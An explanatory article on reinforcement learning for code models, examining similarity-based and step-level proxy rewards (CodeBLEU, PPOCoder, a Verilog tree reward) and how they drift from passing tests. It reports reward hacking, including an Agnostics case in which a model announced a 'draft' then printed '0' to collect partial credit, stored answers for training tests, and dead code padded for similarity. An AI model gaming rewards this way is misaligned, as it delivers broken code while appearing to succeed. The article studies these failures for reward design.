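# Similarity and step-level rewards in reinforcement learning for code, and how they drift from passing tests

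## How code models learn from test results, and why other rewards are added

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) over very large collections of text and code, and then fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes programs, a computer runs them against unit tests, which are short checks that a given input produces the expected output, and training makes programs like those that passed more likely. Nobody has to write a reference solution or grade programs by hand, and the tests check what a program does, regardless of how its code looks.

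The method's weakness is that a test result contains little information. The model gets only one result per finished program, and on a hard problem its attempts often all fail. Researchers have therefore tried adding other rewards, such as rewards for resembling a known correct solution or for writing individual lines that a second model scores as promising. These give the model something to learn from when the test results don't. However, they measure something other than correctness, so a model can learn to raise them without writing more programs that work.

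### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of problems, each with its own unit tests. The model writes several programs for each problem, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. An isolated environment runs each program on the tests and turns the result into a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the token choices in the better-scoring programs become more probable. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, so each update required 1,024 programs and a full run of 768 updates required nearly 800,000.

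Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token given the problem and everything written so far. An outcome reward is given once per finished program, based on running its tests, which are called the training tests. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, give the usual form, which is 1 if the program passes all unit tests and 0 otherwise. Some systems also grade failures. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, assign +1 for a full pass, −0.3 for a failed test, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that does not compile.

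### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 means little on a problem that the policy nearly always solves, and a great deal on one that it almost never solves. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, the amount by which a program did better or worse than expected. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, the expectation comes from a critic, a second model that predicts the coming reward. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it is expensive, and it is hard to train when the only reward falls on the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that drops the critic, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It scores each program against the others sampled for the same problem:

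Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of program i, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight programs and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. Every token in a program receives that program's advantage.

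Most versions also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output probabilities from moving away from those of the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001 and replaced the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps, while Li and colleagues left the penalty out. With settings this loose, a policy can move far from the starting model.

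Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward differences within a group, which matters once anyone adds a second reward. If four programs pass and four fail, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight fail, but an added score gives four of them 0.50 and the other four 0.51, the advantages are again +1 and −1. A difference of 0.01 in a stand-in score therefore moves the policy as much as the difference between working and broken code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, dropped the division for this sort of reason. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small differences in behaviour gaining enormous weight in groups where every attempt was equally correct.

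### When every attempt fails

If all eight programs fail under a pass-or-fail reward, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy does not change. If each program independently passes with probability p, the chance that all n programs in a group fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 8, this is 0.99⁸, so about 92% of groups give no signal.

| Chance that one program passes | No pass in 8 samples | No pass in 16 | No pass in 64 |
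|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 6% | 61% | 37% | 2% |

More samples help but require more computing. At a 1% success rate, eight times the computing still leaves half the groups without a passing sample. The 6% row is close to the starting success rate that *AMDKernelVault* (2026) reports for models writing GPU kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics chips. Groups in which every sample passes also provide no learning signal. They add pⁿ to the total share of groups without a signal, which is negligible on hard problems.

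Measured figures are in the same range. On MBPP, a benchmark of 974 basic Python problems, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 74% of training groups had an advantage of zero for every attempt. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that training checkpoints with a larger share of all-fail problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of this correlation must exist because weaker models fail more often to begin with, so we can't use it to estimate how much a run would gain from giving the zero-advantage groups a learning signal.

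Dou and colleagues suggest that pass rates fall so low because every conditional statement in a program is another place to go wrong. The chance of a fully correct program is roughly the product of the chances of getting each conditional right. A policy that gets each one right 80% of the time would write a correct program with ten conditionals about 11% of the time.

### One result for a whole program

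A group with both passes and failures does produce an update, but a coarse one. If a forty-line program fails because line 31 has "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", GRPO applies the same negative advantage to all forty lines, lowering the probability of each. A single failing result doesn't show which line was wrong, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Over many samples the errors partly average out, because the good lines also appear in programs that pass, but on hard problems the policy rarely produces passing programs. Dai and colleagues contrast this with human programmers, who look for the faulty part of a failing program instead of rewriting it from scratch.

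The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. When a model acts as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing a repository over many turns, a single test result may cover all of that work. In the training described by the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130.

Even without a new reward, training can avoid penalizing some of the lines that did not cause a failure. Dou and colleagues noticed that a test often runs only part of a program. In one example from their training data, one input ran 75% of the code. The remaining lines cannot have affected the result, so StepCoder leaves them out of the update.

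### Remedies that use only the tests

The simplest response to empty groups is to discard them. The DAPO algorithm, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists among existing fixes, detects groups with identical rewards and samples again. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) applies the same rule in math training, keeping only groups with at least one right answer and one wrong answer. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but the policy learns nothing about problems it never solves, because their groups are discarded.

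StepCoder makes the hard problems easier instead. It gives the policy the problem and most of a known correct solution, and has it write only the ending. When the policy completes enough programs correctly, the starting point moves back towards the beginning, until the policy writes the whole program alone. The possible starting points are the conditional statements in the solution, and their number sets the number of stages. For example, a program with nine conditionals gets three stages, each starting three conditionals further back. StepCoder excludes the given code from the update, so the policy does not learn by copying it.

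Dou and colleagues tested StepCoder on APPS+, their cleaned-up collection of 7,456 programming problems, with a model of 6.7 billion parameters. Ordinary PPO solved 31.7% of the test problems with a single sampled program (pass@1), and StepCoder solved 36.1%. The curriculum alone reached 35.5%, and leaving out unexecuted code alone reached 34.6%. On competition-level problems, the curriculum raised the rate from 5.0% to 8.6%, a gain of about five problems out of about 140. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, the gain over PPO was 0.7 points. The approach needs a correct solution to every training problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) applies the idea to GRPO and adjusts how much of the solution to reveal to reach a chosen success rate, since the signal from a group is strongest when about half its attempts succeed.

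The other obvious candidate is partial credit, where a program that passes seven of ten tests gets a reward of 0.7. This leaves far fewer groups empty, which should speed up learning. Li and colleagues compared this pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing one on three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, using problems outside the training set for evaluation. In their main GRPO run, partial credit led early, but the lead then vanished, and the run ended at 40.9% pass@1 against 40.6% for all-or-nothing. For Qwen3-4B, partial credit was behind, 44.2% to 46.4%. With 16 tries per problem, it scored lower than all-or-nothing in every setting. *Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes weighting the tests by difficulty, but when Li and colleagues tried a weighting of that kind, they got 40.4%.

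Their explanation is that a higher pass rate often does not mean a program is closer to being right. In one problem, a program must compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells. A program that multiplies everything into one huge integer and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. A program with a more useful approach but a logical error passes fewer, so training pushes the policy towards the unproductive approach. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no sampled program passed every test. In 57% of them, partial credit rewarded at least one program with an unproductive approach while penalising one that needed only a small repair. A language model classified the programs as unproductive or repairable, so the exact share is uncertain. The result is still a warning for every reward discussed below, because partial credit at least comes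 from running the code.

### How far current training rests on tests

Despite these problems, the training recipes that companies published in 2025 and 2026 rely on running code. *DeepSeek-R1* used predefined test cases to reward solutions to competition problems. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models, for both whole answers and steps, out of its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the developers had models write the unit tests and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. For repository work, they rewarded completing the task and penalized exceeding the turn limit and making malformed tool calls. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 executable environments built from real software issues in nine programming languages. *CodeMidas* (2026) uses GRPO on test results without a reward model.

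Composer 2 adds the most extra rewards, including some for coding style and communication, which serve goals other than correctness. Cursor had to keep watching for side effects; at one point the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team writes that people in the field widely regard test results as the most reliable reward for such software tasks. But *When Every Rollout Fails* (November 2026) still treats empty groups as the central obstacle to training agents on hard tasks.

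### Two families of proxy

A proxy reward stands in for correctness without measuring it directly. It is called a shaping reward when developers add it to the outcome reward to make learning easier rather than to change the goal.

A similarity reward scores a program by how closely it resembles a reference solution, which is a known correct program or patch for the same task. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, describes two different uses. PPOCoder (2023) keeps the test reward and adds a comparison of the program's syntax and data flow with those of the reference. SWE-RL (2025) runs no tests and scores a patch by its similarity to the reference patch. Similarity gives any program a graded score, even when every attempt at the problem fails, and can be computed without running code. But most problems have many correct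 solutions, and some look nothing like the reference.

The other family consists of step scores from a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score a partial program or a reasoning step. Dai and colleagues train theirs to predict, at the end of each line, whether the code so far can still be completed into a program that passes the tests. This addresses credit assignment directly, because the score can drop at the line that contains the error. But the score is only a prediction, and a policy trained against it for long enough may learn to write programs that the PRM overrates.

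Masud and colleagues advise using both kinds only as shaping wherever tests are available, and keeping them in line with the final test outcome.

### Four measures, and drift between them

People often confuse four things: the proxy score, passing the training tests, passing tests the model was never rewarded on, and doing what the user wanted. An invented example shows how they differ. A user asks for a function that removes repeated names from a list and keeps the order of first appearance. The reference solution goes through the list and adds each name to the result if it isn't already there.

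One program copies that loop but adds a name only if it is already in the result. It differs from the reference by a word and would score very high on similarity, yet it always returns an empty list. Another program returns stored answers for the inputs in the training tests. It earns full outcome reward but fails on any other input, which held-out tests, the ones never used as reward, would expose. A third program removes the repeats but sorts the names alphabetically. If every list in the held-out tests is already in alphabetical order, it passes those too, but it still gives the user the wrong order on unsorted lists. *The Verification Horizon* argues that any test suite is only a stand-in for what the user intended, and faulty tests can mislead training much as a bad proxy does.

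Drift means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the pass rate on held-out tests stalls or falls. If the two rise together, the proxy is working as intended, so a high proxy score alone does not show whether drift has occurred. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between two rewards when they trained a code model with ten samples per problem. The reward for producing output from which code could be extracted soon came close to its maximum, while the reward from the tests stayed near zero for the whole run.

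*Agnostics* (2025) reports a small case of a model exploiting such a gap. The experiment gave a model a reward of 0.2 for any Lua program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a full pass. The total reward from wrong answers grew faster than the total from full passes. The model began announcing a "draft" and then writing a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". On held-out problems, the models trained this way scored below a related model from the same project. The partial reward also would not have kept groups providing a learning signal for long, because if all eight programs in a group print "0", all eight receive 0.2 and every advantage is zero again.

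## Building a reward from structural similarity to a reference solution

Similarity rewards for code began as evaluation metrics. Researchers often graded generated code with BLEU, a machine translation metric based on how many short runs of consecutive tokens a text shares with a reference. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) objected that a program with a serious logical error can still share most of its tokens with the reference. They added two structural comparisons, one of syntax and one of how values pass between variables. Later work used both comparisons as rewards.

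A small invented task makes it easier to follow the construction. The task is to return the largest item of a list, and the reference solution is a loop:

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for x in items:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

One program copies this loop but writes `x < best`, so it returns the smallest item. Another replaces the whole body with `return max(items)`, which is correct.

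### Matching subtrees

A parser first turns each program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how the program's statements and expressions nest. Each statement or expression is a node, with its parts below it. In the loop above, the `if` statement has the comparison `x > best` and the assignment `best = x` below it. The names and numbers at the ends of the branches are called leaves.

A subtree is a node together with everything below it. Microsoft's published code for CodeBLEU lists a subtree for every node that has other nodes below it. It then counts how many of the reference's subtrees also occur in the generated program, and divides by the number of subtrees in the reference:

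AST score = reference subtrees found in the generated program / all reference subtrees

The reference loop has 15 subtrees, ranging from the whole file down to small pieces such as `items[0]`. A subtree counts only if all of it matches, so one small difference also prevents every larger subtree that contains it from matching. For example, a program that looped over `items[1:]` to avoid comparing the first item with itself would be just as correct, but its loop, function body, function and file would no longer match. Its AST score would be 11/15, or 0.73.

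Ren and colleagues left out the leaves to compare syntax regardless of naming. In Microsoft's code, a leaf appears within a larger subtree only as a type, such as "identifier" for any name or "integer" for any whole number. Operator symbols do not appear, because the code compares a printed form of the tree that omits them. The subtree for `x > best` is therefore identical to the one for `x < best`, and the reversed loop matches all 15 subtrees for a score of 1. The correct one-liner shares only the parameter list with the reference, so it scores 1/15, or 0.07.

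### Matching data flow

A data-flow graph shows which variables get their values from which others. Ren and colleagues explain why it is needed with a function that should return the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. BLEU gives this program 95.47 out of 100, and the AST comparison gives it 100 because the two trees differ only in a leaf.

Microsoft's code builds the graph by going through the tree and making an entry for each place a variable appears, recording which variables its value comes from. For the line `best = x`, it records that `best` gets its value from `x`. It then renames the variables by order of appearance, so programs with different names but the same data flow still match. To compute the score, the code looks for each of the reference's entries in the generated program, matching each of the program's entries at most once, and divides the number of matches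 by the number of entries in the reference.

The reference loop has 11 entries. Operators produce no entries, so the reversed loop again matches all 11 and scores 1. The one-liner has two entries, both for `items`, and scores 2/11, or 0.18.

Returning the wrong variable lowers the data-flow score only slightly. If the loop ended with `return x`, it would return the last item of the list and still match 10 of the 11 entries. The correct loop over `items[1:]` matches only 7. The scoring code treats the number 1 as another variable, which changes the variable numbering, so the entries involving `x` no longer match.

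### The CodeBLEU formula

CodeBLEU combines the two structural scores with two scores based on tokens:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted BLEU + γ · AST score + δ · data-flow score

Weighted BLEU compares single tokens and gives keywords of the programming language, such as `int` and `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. Microsoft's code weights each of the four component scores at 0.25 by default. Ren and colleagues recommend 0.1 for each token score and 0.4 for each structural score.

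The CodeBLEU paper gives the example of a short Java function whose generated version has a wrong return type, a misnamed variable, a constant of the wrong type and a missing closing brace. It scores 75.43 on BLEU and 74.91 on weighted BLEU. It matches 13 of 21 subtrees, for a score of 61.90, and 2 of 3 data-flow entries, for 66.67. With equal weights, the four scores average 69.73.

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU by having ten programmers rate the output of several systems from 1 to 5. CodeBLEU's correlation with these ratings was between 0.970 and 0.979 on three tasks, compared with 0.923 to 0.967 for BLEU. But each correlation uses only the average scores of three or four systems. It shows that CodeBLEU can rank systems roughly as programmers do, but provides very little evidence of whether it can pick the better of two programs for the same problem, as a reward must. The comparison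 also used people's ratings instead of test results.

### PPOCoder's reward

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the two structural scores into a reward. Their method, PPOCoder, leaves out the token scores and adds up four terms:

reward = test result + AST score + data-flow score − β · KL penalty

The test result takes the same four values as in StepCoder (+1 for a full pass, −0.3 for a failed test, −0.6 for a crash, −1 for a compile error). Where a dataset has no unit tests, the program gets +1 for compiling and −1 otherwise. The reward includes the test result and the similarity scores at the last token and subtracts the KL penalty at every token. The weight β was between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on the task.

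Both similarity scores count in full whether or not the program works. Even code that does not compile can receive them, because the parser can still build a partial tree. The faulty Java function above would get −1 + 0.62 + 0.67 = 0.29, more than the −0.3 for a program that runs but gives a wrong answer and looks nothing like the reference.

The table gives the totals for the list task, calculated from Microsoft's matching rules rather than taken from a training run. Shojaee and colleagues modelled their rules on Microsoft's. The totals leave out the KL penalty, which is zero at the start of training because the policy and the starting model are still the same.

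| Program | Correct? | Test result | AST score | Data-flow score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference loop | Yes | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Loop over `items[1:]` | Yes | +1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 2.37 |
| Loop with the comparison reversed | No | −0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Loop that returns `x` | No | −0.3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.61 |
| `return max(items)` | Yes | +1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 1.25 |

Both broken loops get a higher reward than the correct one-liner because the similarity scores can add up to 2, while passing the tests instead of failing one adds only 1.3. If a policy wrote only these two kinds of program, training would push it towards the broken loops. Correct programs that resemble the reference still rank above the broken loops, so how much this matters depends on how often the policy writes correct solutions that differ from the reference.

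Keeping the operator symbols in the tree would help only slightly. The reversed comparison would then stop seven subtrees from matching, from the comparison itself up to the whole file. The broken loop's AST score would drop to 8/15 and its total to 1.23, just below the one-liner's 1.25.

Dividing by the reference's count also means that extra code lowers the reward very little. Suppose a program starts with `return max(items)` and then repeats the reference loop underneath, where it can never run. This program passes the tests and matches 12 of the 15 subtrees and all 11 data-flow entries. Its total reward is 2.80, more than double what it would be without the dead code.

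### What PPOCoder achieved

Shojaee and colleagues applied PPOCoder to CodeT5, a family of small code models. The largest gains were in how often the code compiled. In one experiment, a 220-million-parameter model completed the last 25 tokens of Python functions. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share identical to the original code hardly changed (42.61% to 42.63%). The dataset had no unit tests, so the experiment couldn't measure how many of the additional compiling programs were correct.

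They also trained models to translate programs between six languages, again without unit tests. The compilation rate rose for every target language; for translations into Java, it went from 64.73% to 86.95%. Average CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the references, changed by less than one point for each target language and fell for Python and C, even though the reward contained two of its four parts.

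They then ran the translation models on a separate benchmark that does have tests. The share of translations that passed rose from 31.9% to 56.3%, and the share with compile errors fell from 43.2% to 13.3%. The share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from about 10% to 13.4%. So most of the improvement seems to come from translations that previously did not compile.

Shojaee and colleagues used APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems with unit tests, for the task of writing programs from a description, with half the problems for training. PPOCoder reached a pass@1 of 1.74%, compared with 1.30% for the same model before reinforcement learning and 1.71% for CodeRL, an earlier method that also learns from unit tests. The lead over CodeRL amounts to one or two problems out of 5,000. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so even a larger lead would not have isolated the effect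 of the similarity scores.

An ablation, in which researchers leave out parts of a method to see what each contributes, is better suited to this. The main ablation of PPOCoder's reward measured whether translations from Java to Python compiled, but not whether they passed tests. With the compiler's result and the data-flow score in the reward, 73.2% of translations compiled. With the compiler's result and the AST score, 87.4% did, and with all three, 92.1%. With the two similarity scores but not the compiler's result, 87.9% still compiled.

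Shojaee and colleagues do report one comparison with test results. They trained versions of the model on APPS with different rewards and ran them on MBPP, the set of basic Python problems, without further training:

| Reward during training | Programs that compile | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (CodeT5 before reinforcement learning) | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Test result | 71.2% | 16.4% |
| Test result and AST score | 90.2% | 18.3% |
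| Test result and data-flow score | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| Test result and both scores | 96.5% | 26.1% |

Adding both scores raised pass@1 by almost ten points, the paper's strongest result for similarity rewards. The two scores seem to have helped in different ways. The share of compiling programs that passed, roughly estimated by dividing pass@1 by the compilation rate, was 23% with the test result alone, 20% with the AST score added and 28% with the data-flow score added. The AST score thus made many more programs compile without making the compiling ones more likely to be correct, whereas the data-flow score may have improved correctness.

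PPOCoder's models had at most 770 million parameters, and about half of their Python programs initially did not compile, so any reward that taught them valid syntax could improve them a lot. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that already solved 46.0% of MBPP. Its reward still includes a data-flow score, but with a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for unit tests. Syntax and the findings of a linter, a program that looks for common mistakes in code, also have weights of 0.1 each.

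With such weights, the correct solution in the list example scores higher. If passing the tests counts as 1 and failing as 0, the tests and the data-flow score together give the one-liner about 0.72 and the reversed loop 0.10. Pass@1 on MBPP rose to 65.3% after training. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not run a version without the data-flow score, so its share of the gain is unknown.

### Choosing what to compare

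Anyone designing a similarity reward has to decide whether variable names should matter. Ignoring them avoids penalizing a program for a harmless choice. In another example from Ren and colleagues, a correct program differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. It scores 75.71 on BLEU but 100 on both structural measures, which brings its CodeBLEU to 88.04. However, ignoring names can also hide errors where the right names are in the wrong places. A function that returns `b - a` instead of `a - b` has the same tree and data flow as the reference, so it would receive full marks on both structural measures.

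A swapped name or a reversed operator changes only one or two tokens in a whole program, so it barely lowers a token score. The program that returned the wrong variable still had a BLEU score of 95.47. Token scores also penalize correct programs that are worded differently from the reference. Another reason Shojaee and colleagues avoided token matching in this stage of training is that they think too much of it leads a model to memorize its training data. They used a KL penalty in place of CodeRL's token-matching loss. Their model solved 68.2% of MBPP problems within 80 attempts, compared with 63.0% for CodeRL.

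Using several reference solutions may make the reward fairer to unusual programs, depending on how it combines them. APPS supplies 23 Python solutions per problem on average. Microsoft's code adds up the matches for all references and divides by the total number of subtrees or data-flow entries. Suppose the list task had both the loop and the `max` program as references. The one-liner would be identical to one of them but match only 8 of 22 subtrees and 4 of 13 data-flow entries. Its total would be 1.67, compared with 1.43 for the reversed loop.

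Comparing each program only with its closest reference would widen the gap, to 3.00 against 1.70. This rule seems better, but under it each added reference also lets wrong programs that nearly copy it score well. A correct program that resembles none of the references gains nothing under either rule.

The score also depends on how matches are counted. The formula in *CodeBLEU* limits how often a subtree in the generated program can count as a match. Microsoft's AST code has no such limit and only checks whether each reference subtree occurs somewhere in the generated program. If the reference contains the same kind of assignment five times, a program that contains it once gets credit for all five. The data-flow code does remove each entry once it has matched.

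### A tree reward for Verilog

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, designed a tree comparison for Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A Verilog design consists largely of blocks that run at the same time, so two designs can list the same blocks in a different order and describe the same circuit. A comparison that depends on order would penalize a design just for listing its blocks in a different order from the reference.

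Their method first removes variable names and constant values from both trees but, unlike Microsoft's code, keeps the types of operators. It then compares the trees from the top down. If two nodes have different types, their similarity is 0. If they have the same type, the method pairs each child of the first node with the most similar unused child of the same type under the second, regardless of order. The similarity of the two nodes is the sum of the pairs' similarities divided by the larger of the two nodes' child counts. Two leaves of the same type have a similarity of 1.

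Partial matches therefore count, and an error lowers the score less the more deeply it is nested. Suppose one of a design's four statements is an assignment with the right target but the wrong operator. The assignment has a similarity of 0.5, and the design has (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With CodeBLEU's exact matching, neither the assignment nor the design would have counted. Dividing by the larger number also makes superfluous code lower the score, which removes the incentive to pad.

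The reward is ten times the similarity. Code that the parser cannot turn into a tree gets −5, and output that is not Verilog code at all gets −10. Wang and colleagues did not include test results in the reward, so a wrong design can earn the maximum. A counter that resets at the wrong number would earn it, because the method discards constants. A design with the two branches of an `if` statement swapped would also earn it, because the method ignores order even where order matters.

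They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on about 800 pairs of specifications and reference designs. On RTLLM2.0, a benchmark of 50 design tasks, the share of designs that passed their simulation tests rose from 30.1% to 31.9%. With 20 attempts per task, that is about 18 more passing designs out of 1,000. On the VerilogEval benchmark, the pass rate rose from 58.4% to 61.6%, while the share of designs that compiled rose much more, from 76.3% to 85.1%.

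Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the similarity score that compares nodes strictly in order. The model trained with it scored 27.5% on RTLLM2.0, lower than before reinforcement learning.

Even with the better version, Wang and colleagues found that the pass rate on RTLLM2.0, measured every five training steps, peaked early. They describe steps 20 to 50 as a learning stage and steps 50 to 100 as a "deviation" stage, in which the model moved away from its best performance. They attribute this to a mismatch between the reward and the benchmark, since a comparison with one reference design cannot fully capture what the specification requires.

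## Does rewarding similarity lead to programs that pass tests?

In the Verilog experiment, rewarding similarity to a reference design raised the pass rate for a few dozen training steps, and then the rate fell. Knowing beforehand how closely a similarity score follows test results would help, but published correlations range from below 0.2 to above 0.9, largely because some researchers compared single programs and others compared the average scores of whole models.

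### Correlations for programs and for models

In *MATCH*, Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) compared CodeBLEU and other metrics with test results on MBPP-Eval, a collection of Python tasks. Each task has about 24 programs written by various language models and about 100 automatically constructed tests, and the average program passes 28% of its tests. CodeBLEU's correlation with the share of tests passed was 0.189 by Pearson's coefficient, which measures linear relationships, and 0.213 by Spearman's, which compares ranks.

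Kendall's correlation between CodeBLEU and the test results was 0.150. This measure is the easiest of the three to interpret because it counts pairs of programs. It is the share of pairs that the metric and the tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.150 means that CodeBLEU ranked about 57.5% of pairs in the same order as the tests, compared with 50% for random guessing.

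CodeBLEU's comparison of syntax trees and data flow did not help much. BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.128, but ROUGE-1, which counts only the single words two texts share, reached 0.298. CodeBLEU did better on HumanEval, where each program either passed or failed, with correlations of 0.323 for Python and 0.318 for Java, but only 0.157 for C++.

Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, tested 18 models on writing 355 Python functions from real repositories. They got a very different figure, a Pearson correlation of 0.92 between the models' average CodeBLEU and pass@1. But when they plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs separately, the two distributions overlapped considerably. One reason they give is that a missing colon hardly changes a similarity score but stops the program from running.

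Averaging explains how both results can hold. Suppose that correct programs have a mean similarity of 0.45 and incorrect ones 0.35, and that scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.15. If we pick one correct and one incorrect program at random, the correct one has the higher score only 68% of the time. With a pass rate of 30%, the correlation between similarity and passing across individual programs would be about 0.29.

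If one model passes 20% of the time and another passes 40%, their average similarities are 0.37 and 0.39. With ten programs for each of 355 functions, the random error in each average is only about 0.003, so the better model almost always has the higher average similarity. Stronger models probably also write more conventional code when they fail, which would further raise the correlation between similarity and pass rate across models without making similarity better at distinguishing working programs from broken ones.

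OpenAI's researchers had described the overlap in 2021, in the paper that introduced the Codex model and the HumanEval problems. They plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen problems. The incorrect programs often scored higher than the correct ones, and the researchers concluded that optimizing for BLEU is not the same as optimizing for correctness.

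### Ranking programs for the same problem

GRPO compares programs only within a group, so the reward has to rank programs for the same problem correctly. A correlation over many programs doesn't guarantee this. Ghoummaid and colleagues likewise aim for a metric that gives the higher score to the better of two programs for the same task.

A correlation that pools different problems can be misleading here. Easy problems tend to have short, conventional solutions, so programs for them both resemble the reference and pass. In this invented example, a policy writes four programs for an easy problem and four for a hard one, and similarity is the only reward:

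| Problem | Passes tests? | Similarity | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 0.70 | −1.18 |
| Easy | Yes | 0.72 | −0.51 |
| Easy | Yes | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Easy | No | 0.78 | +1.52 |
| Hard | Yes | 0.30 | −1.60 |
| Hard | No | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Hard | No | 0.38 | +0.53 |
| Hard | No | 0.40 | +1.07 |

Over all eight programs, similarity and passing have a correlation of +0.35, higher than CodeBLEU's correlation on MBPP-Eval. But within each problem, every failing program has a higher similarity score than every passing one. Training on this score would make the failing program for the easy problem more likely and the only working program for the hard problem less likely.

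A short calculation connects the correlation within a group to the effect of an update. Suppose a small update multiplies the weight of each program in the group by 1 + ηA, where A is its advantage and η the size of the step. The group's pass rate p then changes by

change in pass rate = η · c · √(p(1 − p))

where c is the correlation between reward and passing within the group. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, c is 1. If CodeBLEU's 0.189 also held within each problem, a step on CodeBLEU would raise the pass rate about a fifth as much as a step of the same size on the test results. In the example, c is negative for both problems, so both pass rates would fall.

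The analysis so far covers one step on groups that contain both passes and failures. When every program fails, the test reward changes nothing, but the similarity reward still moves the policy towards the reference. That doesn't raise the group's pass rate immediately, but it may lead to a working program later, because the reference is correct and has the maximum similarity score. New problems have no reference to approach, so any gain there must come from something more general the policy has learned. Training runs are needed to find out whether this happens.

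### Training on one reward at a time

Ouyang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training the same models separately on different rewards. The models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanked-out tokens and fill them in over many passes instead of writing from left to right.

Their similarity reward gives a weight of 0.3 to shared runs of one to three tokens and 0.7 to the syntax tree. For the tree part, it counts how often each node type and each parent-child pair of types occurs, instead of looking for matching subtrees. These counts and the tree's depth form a list of numbers for each program, and the reward measures how closely the two lists agree. This method gives unusual solutions more credit. In the list task from the previous section, the tree part would be about 0.7 for `return max(items)`, compared with 0.07 under CodeBLEU's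 rules. But it would be about 0.99 for the loop with the reversed comparison, so the broken program would still score higher.

Another of their rewards is static checking, the score from Pylint, a linter that looks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style. The test reward is the share of tests passed. The results below include LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark built from programming contest problems:

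| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| DiffuCoder | Static checking | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Dream-Coder | Tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | Similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Dream-Coder | Static checking | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |

DiffuCoder scored almost 12 points higher on HumanEval when it was rewarded for similarity than when it was rewarded for passing tests, but slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. Dream-Coder scored higher with the similarity reward on all three.

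The HumanEval gap is weak evidence about similarity, however. These DiffuCoder runs used the hardest part of the training data, where the test reward stayed near zero. Training with a reward that only checked whether the output contained extractable code gave a HumanEval score of 65.2, within one problem of the similarity result, even though that reward contains no information about the task. Similarity scored 2.5 points higher than this reward on MBPP, but 0.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

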